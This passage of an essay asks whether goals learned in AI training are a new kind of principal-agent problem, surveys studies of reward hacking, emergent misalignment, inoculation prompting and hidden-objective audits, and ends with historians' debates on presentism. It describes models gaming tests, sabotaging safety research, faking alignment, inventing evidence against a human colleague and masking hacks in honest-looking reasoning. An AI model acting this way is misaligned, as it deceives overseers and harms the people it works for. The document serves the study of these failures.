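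Hacking earned more reward than the model's honest attempts did, so training actively favored it. Because the rewards were unequal, this is ordinary reward hacking, caused by a faulty reward.

The mark of origin is only partly present, since the model could presumably judge programs to some extent before this training. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) tested whether training can produce new misconduct. Shen trained a smaller model on tasks in which it could do more useful work by breaking a stated rule, for instance by using an outside service more often than its instructions allowed. The reward measured the work accurately but didn't penalize breaking the rule. After training, the model broke rules on tasks where it had broken none in 36 earlier attempts.

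No violations in 36 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, so behavior that looks newly created may already have been present at a low rate. Reward can only strengthen what a model does at least occasionally, so the difference between creating misconduct and amplifying it may depend on how many attempts the researchers observed.

In another of Shen's experiments, breaking the rule was advantageous in only a quarter of the training tasks, yet the model ended up breaking it for gain in 97.9% of its attempts on one kind of task. On 32 unfamiliar tasks, the share that the model completed without a violation rose from 53.1% to 89.1% when training subtracted a point for every attempt that broke a rule. A better reward therefore fixed much of the problem, whereas in CoinRun the reward was already right.

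These findings give little reason to doubt that the worry is old. Arnold's teachers also had to learn what the inspector checked before they could get children through the inspection. Even the quick return of hacking has a parallel in animals, which relearn an old trick faster than they first learned it.

### Whether cheating spreads

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tests went on to misbehave in other ways. The team trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to cheating, and told them about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through invented documents. After learning to cheat, the models cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged AI safety research and faked agreement with their training.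 Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes hacking as acceptable, largely prevented hacking from leading to broad misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) explains that the models still hacked.

This is informative because the models did much the same thing for the same reward with or without the prompt. A child who takes biscuits with permission and one who takes them in secret eat the same biscuits, but only the second practices sneaking. "Cheat when it's allowed" and "ignore what people want" can earn the same reward on a programming test, and the wording of the prompt seems to influence which of them the model learns. The wider misbehavior therefore seems to depend on which of these equally rewarded lessons the model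 learned. The hacking itself doesn't, because the faulty tests rewarded it directly.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems with tests they deliberately made wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The models that learned to hack eventually hacked nearly every time. As their hacking increased, they also misbehaved more on unrelated evaluations. An inoculation prompt kept that misbehavior close to the level of models that had never learned to hack.

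Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to speak well of hacking and defended it in debates. But after learning to hack, it behaved worse than reward hackers not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

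The researchers suspect that the model had already learned to associate reward hacking with general bad conduct from its original training text, and that the new documents were too few to break this link. If so, the origin of the bad conduct is in doubt. People have long said that whoever steals an egg will steal an ox, and a model that has read enough writing of this kind may behave accordingly once training teaches it to reward hack. A sceptic could even argue that this old belief about human character helped to cause the new behavior. The training still had an effect, since the models misbehaved much more after it, but it may have brought out a character they had read about instead of creating a new one.

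Other attempts to repeat the result were less successful. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports experiments on four open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to hack under most conditions, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent. In one test, a trading assistant can get its own program expanded by inventing evidence that a human colleague broke the rules. One trained model did this 65% of the time but gave bad answers to general questions only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time. Inoculation had no measurable benefit, but this is weak evidence against it because there was so little misbehavior to prevent on most of the tests.

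In one experiment, a model penalized for drifting too far from its original behavior often hacked while writing as though it were solving the problem honestly. Researchers should therefore be careful about treating a model's written reasoning as evidence of its goals.

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that hacking spread even less to other misbehavior. They trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a more varied set of coding tasks without telling them how to cheat. Both learned to hack anyway, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first. Both models scored about zero on the six tests of misbehavior that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test, as it had before training.

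Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the reverse of inoculation. During training, they told GPT-OSS that hacking was evil and that it must never hack. If models learn from what the prompt says about hacking, this might have made the model behave worse, because every hack would defy an instruction. The hack rate dipped and then recovered, and the misbehavior still didn't spread.

The researchers conclude that their models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. They argue that a general drive for reward would have raised hacking fairly evenly across tasks with a score to game, but the models hacked often on tasks like those in training and much less elsewhere. In one maze task, the model could find the file that determined its reward and exploit its contents. It did so when it came across the file but rarely went looking for it, whereas a model with a general drive for reward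 would have searched harder.

In the experiments where misbehavior spread, the researchers had told the models about the hacks beforehand, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov had not. That may explain the different results, perhaps because describing the hacks encourages a model to treat hacking as a single trait that goes with a bad character. But the models and tasks also differed, and Yudelson and Ivanov admit that their training may not have been long or intense enough for misbehavior to spread.

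Inoculation may also lower a model's misalignment score without removing the misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. An inoculated model might behave well on standard tests but badly when a prompt resembles its training data.

So far, the evidence that reward training can produce hacking is much stronger than the evidence that hacking develops into a general goal. In most of these experiments, the models' learned behavior looks more like a set of habits, some of which carry over to new tasks. The model that framed its colleague is harder to describe in terms of habits, because nobody had rewarded it for anything similar.

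### Planting a goal and looking for it

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model a goal, then asked people who didn't know the goal to identify it.

Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about flaws in reward models (networks that stand in for human raters), such as a supposed tendency to score recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. Afterwards, the model also exploited other flaws described in the documents, though it had never been rewarded for exploiting them.

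This is better evidence of a goal than the hacking experiments provide. The model did whatever it believed reward models liked, so its behavior depended on a goal and on beliefs about how to achieve it. A model that had only learned habits would have repeated the tricks it had practiced.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it, and three of them found its objective. The successful teams could search the training data and examine the model's internal activity, while the fourth could only chat with the model.

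The hidden objective came from training and carried over to new situations, but it doesn't meet the equal-reward criterion. Marks and colleagues deliberately trained the model to have this goal, much as Dr. Gall gave his robots new capacities. Someone who doubts that learned goals are a new kind of goal can therefore accept the whole experiment. Ischomachus claimed to give his stewards new ends by rewarding them, and investigators have long searched people's records for motives they wouldn't admit to. Reading a model's internal activity is a new way to detect a goal, but it doesn't show that the goal itself is of a new kind.

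In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give reasons not to expect every audit to go so well. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and trained the models not to admit to them. Another language model then audited each version and could make ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The auditor found the behavior in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the model. It succeeded 58% of the time with its best tool, which used a third model to write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue.

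Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behavior. The best tool worked more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it, but helped much less with models that had learned from examples of it. Marks and colleagues also used documents, which may have made their model easier to catch. Similarly, *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that when models were given biases in medical tasks, an auditor identified the bias more often the more readily the model mentioned it (a correlation of 0.79).

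No documents would describe a learned proxy goal, because nobody would have known to write them. The auditors could still search the training data, but in every example they read, the intended goal and the learned one would lead to much the same behavior.

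## The argument that goals created by training are new in kind

Some writers on AI think goals created by training are a new kind of problem because someone auditing a model for a hidden goal doesn't start with a fair idea of what the model wants. An employer interviewing job applicants does, since applicants want money and probably some respect and a short commute. These writers rarely make the whole case in one place. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people who expect AI to destroy the world offer "no standard argument to respond to".

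Put into premises, the case for novelty is roughly this:

1. A human delegate arrives with ends of his own, which the principal can guess because they share a human nature.
2. A trained system has no ends before training.
3. Training selects on behavior, and many different ends would produce the same behavior.
4. The principal can't read the end that results, and can't rely on wages, shame or punishment to control it.

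Therefore, someone who trains a system faces a different kind of problem from someone who employs a person.

LaCroix grants much of premise 2 when he says that an artificial agent has no inherent values. Kolt's doubts about incentives support premise 4. Nick Bostrom comes closer to making the whole argument, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come closest, though none of them states it in quite this form.

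### Bostrom's two problems and systems that grow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses two problems that any project to build a highly intelligent AI would face. The sponsors have to get the engineers they hire to serve the sponsors' interests, and the engineers have to get the AI to pursue the goals they intend. John Danaher, who summarized Bostrom's chapter on these problems for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, treats the sponsors' problem as a standard one and calls the engineers' problem unique.

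Bostrom's own labels are milder. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group guide to the book, gives them as the "first" and "second principal-agent problem", which treats them as problems of the same kind. The engineers' problem is harder mainly because the AI may become more capable than they are and because they can't rely on watching its behavior. Neither reason has much to do with training. An extremely intelligent AI with hand-written goals would raise the same problem. The CoinRun agent got its goal from training but is much too simple to raise it. So Bostrom is a good source for the claim that behavior is a poor guide to an AI's goals, but his distinction doesn't depend on premise 2.

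Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say more about where goals come from. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has a chapter titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and its online supplement, in *Resources for Chapter 2*, contrasts "grown" with "carefully crafted or engineered". According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, researchers originally hoped to discover the principles of intelligence and build from them, as aeronautical engineers work out which shapes make good wings. When progress was slow, they turned to methods that produce intelligent behavior without explaining it.

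This argument contrasts neural networks with machines such as airplanes. Someone could accept that contrast and still think a neural network is a lot like a child or a sheepdog, which also grow and which people train without understanding how their brains work. To show that the problem is new, Yudkowsky and Soares also have to show that what grows is unlike a person. The obvious difficulty is that language models learn from people.

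### Motives learned from human writing

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, and later train it to be a helpful assistant. The text presumably includes descriptions of faithful butlers, embezzling stewards and treacherous royal advisers, so the model has many human motives to draw on before anyone rewards it for doing a task.

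This objection does not strictly refute premise 2, because learning to predict text is also training. But it weakens the contrast with human delegates. If a model's goals come from human writing, a principal may be able to guess at them from what she knows about people.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, develop this idea in detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. They compare a language model to an author who has to understand all the characters in a story. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. An early version of Claude, trained only to predict text, continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needed some grasp of what a disloyal friend wants and how he would hide it.

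On this view, later training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain emergent misalignment. A model that learns to put security flaws in people's code may also express a wish to harm humanity, because someone who would secretly sabotage a customer's program probably has other bad traits. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls this wider misbehavior and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters.

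If this is right, the sceptic's case is much stronger. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior in AI to have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. They warn that a model might portray the Assistant as resenting menial work it never agreed to do, and sabotage its developer out of revenge. This is roughly the plot of the old stories about artificial slaves, and those stories may be one reason it could happen. It is hard to imagine that anyone had rewarded Claude Opus 4 for wanting paperclips, but when the researchers started its private reasoning for it with a remark about being careful not to reveal its secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips", the standard example in writing about AI disasters.

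Yudkowsky and Soares reply that predicting people is different from being like them. In *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, another part of the supplement, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She doesn't get drunk herself, and she would predict them less well if she did, because she might confuse one with another. People can predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, which works because human brains are built alike. A language model doesn't start with anything like a human brain, so it has to predict people some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a chatbot's humane manner is a mask over something that isn't very human.

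The example of the actress is a good reason to think a model needn't feel angry to write an angry letter, but it is less helpful on goals. The actress had a home and a career before she walked into the bar, and they give her reasons to stop acting when the job is over. A language model had no earlier life. If it wants things only in the sense that its characters do, their goals are the only ones it has. In the weaker sense of "goal" that applies to the CoinRun agent, a model that reliably acts like a resentful steward has a resentful steward's goals.

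Whether there is anything behind the character is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it treated the words as part of a data file and continued the file. A model with goals of its own behind the character might have shown some sign of them once it was no longer playing that character.

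A less comfortable result came from a test in which researchers wrote a message from a user who promises to flip a coin. If it lands heads, the user will ask for a simple probability about dice, and if it lands tails, for a program to poison a city's water supply. The researchers stopped the message just before the outcome and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, the version of the model without the later training gave each outcome about an even chance. The user was speaking, not the Assistant, but the Assistant's preferences still affected which outcome the model wrote. Either the whole model has acquired those preferences, or the Assistant character's traits affect everything the model writes.

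*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) found that models chose their goals differently from people. Telling the models to act as human participants hardly made their choices more like people's, although Gemini 2.5 Pro showed biases similar to people's on a second kind of task. This is some evidence that models don't simply adopt human motives, but choosing what to work on in a psychology experiment is very different from deciding whether to betray an employer.

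A model could also deceive people without playing a deceitful character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be sincere, so studying his motives would not reveal the problem, even though the user is misled.

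So premises 1 and 2 hold best for systems that learn from reward alone. Such systems can become very capable. In 2017, Silver and colleagues reported networks that started with random parameters and reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without studying any human games. But for language models, Marks and colleagues think training is more likely to adapt characters the model already has than to build a new source of goals, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

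### Raising children and breeding animals

Parents can't see a child's motives any better than a trainer can see a network's. They praise and punish what they see the child do, and hope the child learns the right lesson. So premise 3 is also true of upbringing, and we can use basic probability to state the similarity exactly.

Suppose a couple hire a nanny. She may be patient with their children because she is kind (K) or because she wants a good reference (R). After watching her for a month, they should judge the odds by Bayes' rule:

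$$\frac{P(K \mid \text{conduct})}{P(R \mid \text{conduct})} = \frac{P(\text{conduct} \mid K)}{P(\text{conduct} \mid R)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(R)}$$

If both motives would lead to the same month of patience, the middle fraction is 1, and the parents' odds don't change over the month. If they thought kindness was four times as likely as the other motive when they hired her, they should still think so. The same is true of the CoinRun agent, where "get the coin" and "go right" both predict a perfect score.

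The two cases differ in where the starting odds come from. The parents have known a lot of people and are people themselves, so their four to one is probably not a wild guess. The designers of CoinRun had much less relevant experience to draw on. Premise 3 therefore separates trained systems from people only if premise 1 is also true, and the persona theory weakens premise 1 for language models. Marks and colleagues discuss the view that further training works much like Bayes' rule, with the human text supplying the starting odds for different kinds of character. They think this view is somewhat too strong, but if it is even roughly true, developers have some basis for their starting odds.

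Comparing models to children has also been useful in practice. To explain why inoculation prompting helps, Marks and colleagues use the example that a child praised for bullying learns to bully, while one praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act.

Animal breeding is a better match for premise 3 in one respect, because breeders sometimes change what an animal wants. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes, choosing the ones in each generation that were tamest around people. Some of their descendants whined for human attention and wagged their tails. Belyaev had selected for behavior, and the result was animals that enjoyed company. Unlike Clever Hans, who already liked carrots before his training, these foxes wanted something that most of their ancestors apparently did not.

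Someone who thinks learned goals are new can reply that Belyaev's foxes already ate, played, mated and felt fear before he started, and that breeding made some of these tendencies stronger and others weaker. Even careless selection would not have produced a fox whose main goal was to reach the right-hand side of its surroundings. A child's upbringing likewise acts on needs the child was born with. Reward training on a random network has no such starting point, so it can produce goals that no breeder or parent has had to consider. A language model is somewhere between the random network and the fox, and probably closer to the fox.

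### Reading motives and influencing them

The weaker of Premise 4's two claims is that nobody can read a model's goals. Nobody can read an employee's mind either, and developers can at least copy a model, rerun it and look at its internal activity. Kolt noted that this allows experiments that nobody could run on a person.

If a model reuses what it learned from human characters, reading its motives should become even easier. Researchers could find the pattern of activity associated with deceitful characters in books, then watch for it when the model is acting as the Assistant. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns the model learned from human text may be the easiest to interpret, and that researchers may be finding them mainly for that reason.

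The claim about wages, shame and punishment is stronger, but it has exceptions. *Superintelligence 13* reports Hanson's argument that people trust their neighbors because they all live under the same laws and institutions, not because they have checked their neighbors' values. He thinks AI systems could live under those laws and institutions too.

*How to Count AIs* similarly argues that an AI will need money, energy and computing power whatever it wants, so a large enough fine should deter it even if nobody knows its goal. But it is hard to decide whom to fine, because an AI can copy itself, split up, merge with others and disappear, and fining the wrong copy deters nobody. The paper proposes a company that people own but AI systems run, which could hold property and face lawsuits. The systems in charge would have good reason to keep out any AI with different goals, since it might waste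 the company's money or get the company sued.

This is an ingenious answer to premise 4 because it doesn't require the judge and the defendant to share a nature. But it works only on a system that plans ahead and can connect the fine with what it did. The CoinRun agent would keep running to the right despite a lawsuit. Even if a system does respond, a fine discourages some ways of pursuing the goal without changing the goal.

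Bostrom himself discusses a kind of wage for AI. Engineers would build a system whose only final goal is to receive reward tokens, secret strings of numbers that its principals hand over as long as it cooperates. The first token would give it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99% of what was left, and so on, so all the tokens after the first would together be worth 1% of the maximum. A plot that raised the risk of losing the first token from 1% to 2% would lower the AI's expected satisfaction by about 0.99% of the maximum. Since the AI would get most of the remaining 1% by cooperating anyway, it would have little reason to take that risk. As Danaher recounts, Bostrom doubts that this would be safe, partly because the AI might not trust people to keep handing over tokens.

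The scheme has a more basic problem if the AI is trained. The engineers would first have to give it getting tokens as its only goal. If they could do that reliably, they wouldn't have the problem of learned proxy goals, and they could presumably choose a better goal.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whom *Superintelligence 13* also quotes, thinks there is a simpler solution, which is to reprogram an AI if we don't like what it does. We can't do that with people, and Kelly is right that writers on AI risk sometimes pass over this advantage too quickly. But reprogramming a neural network usually means training it more, which again selects on behavior. Someone also has to notice that something is wrong. Kelly wrote that, as far as he could tell, no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted, but OpenAI must have regretted it when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

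### Markets, bureaucracies and corporations

Another group of critics thinks AI belongs with the large impersonal systems that already run much of modern life, rather than with the people and animals it has been compared to so far.

In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) start from an internet joke, popular in the AI industry, that pictures a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. Lovecraft's shoggoths were artificial servants that rebelled against their makers. *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023), a post about the essay, states the moral of the joke, that language models may be untrustworthy servants too. Farrell and Shalizi accept the comparison but think markets and bureaucracies are older monsters of a similar kind.

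They explain the resemblance between markets, bureaucracies and language models more fully in *AI as social technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A market reduces everything that goes into making a loaf of bread to a price, and a bureaucracy reduces a family's circumstances to the boxes on a form. Both discard most of the detail so that millions of strangers can deal with one another, and a language model does something similar to a vast body of writing. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in *Science*, makes the same comparison.

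Farrell and Shalizi don't think that markets or bureaucracies want anything, and they call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They agree with the sceptic that today's worries are old, but their main reason is awkward for the sceptic's case. They think people have long made the mistake of treating impersonal systems as though they had wills of their own. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, the unfaithful servant was never a good comparison for markets or AI.

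Farrell and Shalizi's argument is persuasive about a model that only predicts text. It is harder to apply to systems that developers train by reward to carry out long tasks on their own. If we assign goals to the agents in Brown and Young's mazes, we can predict what they will do, whether or not they have anything like a will. Farrell and Shalizi also think that some of the summaries inside a language model may match no human concept. That gives premise 4 some support, because anyone can at least read a bureaucratic form, while such summaries may be unreadable to people.

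Corporations are a more promising precedent, because they do pursue something. O'Reilly (2023), in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, argues that we have already built machines like Bostrom's imaginary factory, which turns the world into paperclips. He borrows the science fiction writer Charlie Stross's description of corporations as "slow AIs". Their overriding command is to increase profits, and O'Reilly blames it when drug companies push opioids and food companies encourage obesity. The people meant to restrain a company can't easily do so, because it pays them in its own stock, which in O'Reilly's terms gives them the same reward function as the machine they are supposed to govern.

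O'Reilly describes this as a badly written objective. Somebody commanded corporations to make money, and he compares this to King Midas's wish. But his remark that even once-idealistic internet companies gave in to this objective suggests another explanation. Suppose a hundred new companies start with different missions, and investors keep funding only those that grow. After ten years, the survivors will mostly be good at growing, whatever their founders had in mind. Selection on results has then given them an aim that may not appear in any of their mission statements, and nobody has to have chosen it.

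That comes closer to a learned proxy goal than any single servant does. It even escapes premise 1, because a company as such has no human nature to share with anyone. The main difference is that people still do all of a company's work, while a trained network has no staff to question. A regulator can investigate a company's aims by reading its emails and questioning its staff, and a judge can send its directors to prison. Merton's officials may value their rules for their own sake, but they also care about ordinary things such as their pensions.

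### Kind or degree

Whether two problems are the same depends partly on how broadly we describe them. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* describes economists and AI researchers as sharing the problem of getting agents to try to do what we want. Nothing about learned goals is new at that level of description, but everything about them is new if we describe them in terms of parameters and update rules.

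A more useful test is whether the difference changes how we explain the failure, what we predict or what we do about it. If a ten-page contract has one loophole and a hundred-page contract has nine, the difference is only in degree, because careless drafting explains the loopholes in both and redrafting can fix them. A forged signature is a different kind of problem because redrafting would not fix it.

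In *Machines Bureaucracies and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, Danzig groups the three together because they all reduce reality to narrow inputs. He then draws descriptive, predictive and prescriptive insights about machines from experience with bureaucracies and markets. Where such insights hold up, machines probably differ from the other two in degree rather than in kind.

The unjust steward and the CoinRun agent differ in kind on all three counts. Hunger explains what the steward did, anyone could have predicted that he would look for somewhere to live, and higher pay might have kept him honest. The agent behaved as it did because two goals had earned the same reward in training. The researchers had to run experiments to find out which goal it was pursuing, and a more valuable coin would not have changed its behavior.

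Language models are harder to classify. Suppose a model that does a company's accounts has started hiding its mistakes. It may be playing an embarrassed clerk. If so, experience with embarrassed clerks is a good guide, and the model will probably also blame other people and admit mistakes more readily if the prompt makes clear that nobody will be angry. Or hiding mistakes may have earned reward in training because the graders didn't notice the mistakes. In that case, the model should hide mistakes mostly on tasks like the ones it trained on, and a kinder prompt may not help.

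The remedy is new either way, since even an AI that resembles the embarrassed clerk needs retraining rather than better pay. But people disagree about what retraining could achieve. Marks and colleagues want to add stories about admirable AI systems to the text that models learn from. They cite Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that assistants behaved better when the early training text included more descriptions of well-behaved AI, and worse when it included more descriptions of badly behaved AI. Yudkowsky and Soares considered an AI trained only on humanity's kindest words, and wrote of its kindness, "It wouldn't be real." On their view, good role models would make the AI better at playing a kind character without changing the AI that plays it.

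The two sides should therefore expect different results as developers do more reward training. What we know about people should remain a fair guide to what models do if models have few goals beyond those of the character they play, but it should become less reliable if reward training builds goals that no character supplies. Marks and colleagues think this could happen, particularly if developers train models for work unlike anything in human writing, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Reward training grew a great deal during 2025, but when they wrote in February 2026, they had not noticed knowledge of people becoming a less reliable guide to models.

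## When an old text anticipates a new idea, and the risk of presentism

If what we know about people is still a fair guide to language models, old books about people may help us understand the models. But a reader who already knows what a learned proxy goal is will tend to find one even where the author meant something else. Such a reader may take Aesop's single lentil as an example of failed training, and the judge's reasoning in *Keech v Sandford* as an argument about AI safety. Historians call this presentism, which means reading or judging past texts by present concepts and concerns. They have argued about it for almost a century, and their arguments help us decide whether an old author really had a later idea.

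### Reading the present into the past

The most famous attack on presentism is Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). The Whigs were an English political party that saw itself as the defender of Parliament and Protestant liberty. Butterfield criticized historians who took the Whigs' side, praised revolutions as long as they succeeded, and told the story of the past so that it justified the present. He didn't cite any of these historians, as a president's column for the American Historical Association (2012) points out.

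Butterfield thought the mistake began with the question a historian asks. People who ask whom they should thank for religious liberty will probably answer Martin Luther, and can then draw a line from him through generations of Whigs to themselves. They soon mistake this line, which is only a "mental trick", for a chain of causes. A historian who studied the sixteenth century for its own sake would be more likely to ask why people then were so inclined to persecute. He might conclude that neither Protestants nor Catholics wanted modern liberty, and that it came out of the clash between them.

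Historians also find it hard to notice when they are making this mistake. Butterfield compares a historian's starting assumptions to a magnet that draws out of the past whatever he went to look for. With a hundred quotations taken out of context, the historian can seem to prove that Luther foreshadowed the modern world. He believes he has found an "anticipation" of his own century, but he has found only a misleading analogy.

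A reader looking for the three marks of a learned proxy goal can easily read them into older texts. Xenophon's landowner Ischomachus rewarded his stewards to make them loyal, which resembles reinforcement learning. But Xenophon was explaining how a gentleman could manage an estate well enough to be useful to his friends and his city, and nobody has shown that his advice on stewards influenced computer science.

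Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, made a related objection about what authors meant. He attacked the view that classic texts contain a "dateless wisdom" that readers can extract by reading each text as if a contemporary had written it. The political theorist John Plamenatz, quoted in The New York Review of Books, held that we learn more about great authors' arguments by weighing them repeatedly than by studying the circumstances in which they wrote.

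Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, argued that this way of reading produces myths. In one, a historian assembles an author's scattered remarks into a doctrine the author never held. Scholars had credited Marsilius of Padua, who died in the fourteenth century, with a view on the separation of powers, a doctrine nobody worked out until long after his death. In another, a historian confuses what a text meant to its author with the significance it acquired later. Some had described John Locke as anticipating the philosophy of George Berkeley, who was a child when Locke published his main work. Skinner replied, "It can scarcely have been Locke's intention to anticipate Berkeley's metaphysics."

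Skinner proposed that we shouldn't say an author meant something if he could never have been brought to accept it as a correct description of what he meant. This rule doesn't require old authors to have used modern words. Merton could easily have accepted that an office's training may give an official a goal that defeats the purpose of the office, since that is close to what he wrote. Whoever wrote the *Life of Aesop* could hardly have accepted that training gave Aesop a hidden goal, because the joke depends on Aesop knowing exactly what his master wants.

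Skinner also denied that there are perennial questions. On his view, each author answers a question of his own, so the answer to "Is this an old worry?" is always no. This seems too strong, because it implies that no one could return to a problem an earlier writer left unsolved. *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism* criticizes him on this point. But his denial is still a useful warning about the weakest version of the claim that learned goals are an old worry. "Will the people who act for me do what I want?" may well be a perennial question, but only because it is broad enough to cover both a thief and a horse that watches its questioner's head.

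### How close is close enough?

Merton contributed to this debate with a 1967 essay on the history of sociological theory, which became the first chapter of the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*. He wanted historians of sociology to do more than summarize old doctrines in chronological order, and he offered them a scale for comparing old ideas with new ones.

At the top of the scale, two people independently arrive at ideas that are identical or serve the same function. If many years separate them, the later person has made a rediscovery, and Merton called the earlier one's achievement a prediscovery. In an anticipation, which ranks lower, the earlier author's idea overlaps with the later one, but he doesn't focus on the same point or draw the same implications. An adumbration is weaker still, a vague foreshadowing from which the earlier author drew almost no implications.

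Adam Smith wrote in 1759 that other people's eyes are the only looking glass in which we can examine our own conduct. In 1902 the sociologist Charles Cooley used the same image for the "looking-glass self", his theory of how people form an idea of themselves. Smith clearly had part of Cooley's idea, but how much credit he deserves depends on how much of the theory is in the rest of his book.

Merton adopted a remark by the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead as a motto: "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." In *Quotations in Context*, Molinsky traces the remark to a 1916 lecture. Whitehead meant that a person can come very near a true theory without grasping what it applies to. Merton was pleased to find that another mathematician, Augustus De Morgan, had said much the same thing half a century earlier.

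Merton called the opposite vice adumbrationism, the determined search for earlier versions of every idea. An extreme adumbrationist treats the faintest resemblance as virtual identity. He also has hindsight, since he looks for the old version after somebody else has published the new one. One way to correct for this is to imagine a reader in 2010 who has never heard of goal misgeneralization. She could learn from Merton's essay on bureaucracy that training people to follow rules may leave them attached to the rules themselves, and from the *Life of Aesop* to be careful how she gives orders.

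Precursors can help show that an idea is true, as well as who had it first. If people who didn't rely on one another keep noticing that means turn into ends, that is some evidence that it really happens. Several people often make the same discovery or invention independently. Sociologists have known this since at least 1922, when William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of examples. Merton (1963) observed that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered this fact too, and insisted that the point was not to ask who said it first.

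### Disciplines that forget

Pitirim Sorokin, who had supervised Merton's doctorate at Harvard, worried more about the opposite fault. In *Fads and Foibles in Modern Sociology and Related Sciences* (1956), he accused younger social scientists of amnesia and a "discoverer's complex". He called them new Columbuses and complained that they claimed to have established "for the first time" what earlier scholars had known for generations. Nichols, in *The Sorokin-Merton relationship*, describes a mixture of solidarity, rivalry and "affectionate ambivalence" between the two men.

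Complaints that researchers reinvent earlier work without acknowledging it also recur. Carrigan (2013), in *The Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Sociologist*, reports one such complaint about sociologists, in a letter from Stephen Mugford. Carrigan asks how research gets forgotten, so that later researchers can present the same findings as new in good faith.

Merton had a partial answer, which Muller explains in *A Mertonian Toolkit*. Sometimes an idea succeeds so completely that people stop naming its source, because everybody in the field seems to know it already. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". An AI researcher who remarks that some agency puts its procedures ahead of its mission is using the idea of goal displacement, perhaps without having heard of Merton. A missing citation is therefore weak evidence that an idea is new, or even that its author didn't get it from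 someone else. Merton warned in *This Week's Citation Classic* that nobody yet knew whether obliteration by incorporation was less common in the social sciences.

Merton took care to credit earlier thinkers. Muller quotes the opening of Merton's 1936 essay on unanticipated consequences, where Merton concedes that virtually every contributor to the history of social thought had touched on the problem. Merton names some of them in a footnote. A similar footnote in his 1940 essay on bureaucracy is more useful than most of the literature on robots to anyone looking for precursors of learned goals. In it, Merton refers to the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who thought that the unintended effects of an action could give rise to new ends, and credits the American psychologist Gordon Allport with the fullest analysis of how this happens.

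Allport published that analysis in 1937 as "The Functional Autonomy of Motives". He argued that a motive can become independent of what first produced it, and imagined a man who goes to sea to earn a living and comes to love it. Years later the man is a rich banker who doesn't need a sailor's wages, but he still longs for the sea. Allport's explanation has something like the mark of origin, and it covers what happens when the reward stops. It has no principal, because nobody sent the man to sea hoping he would come to want something else.

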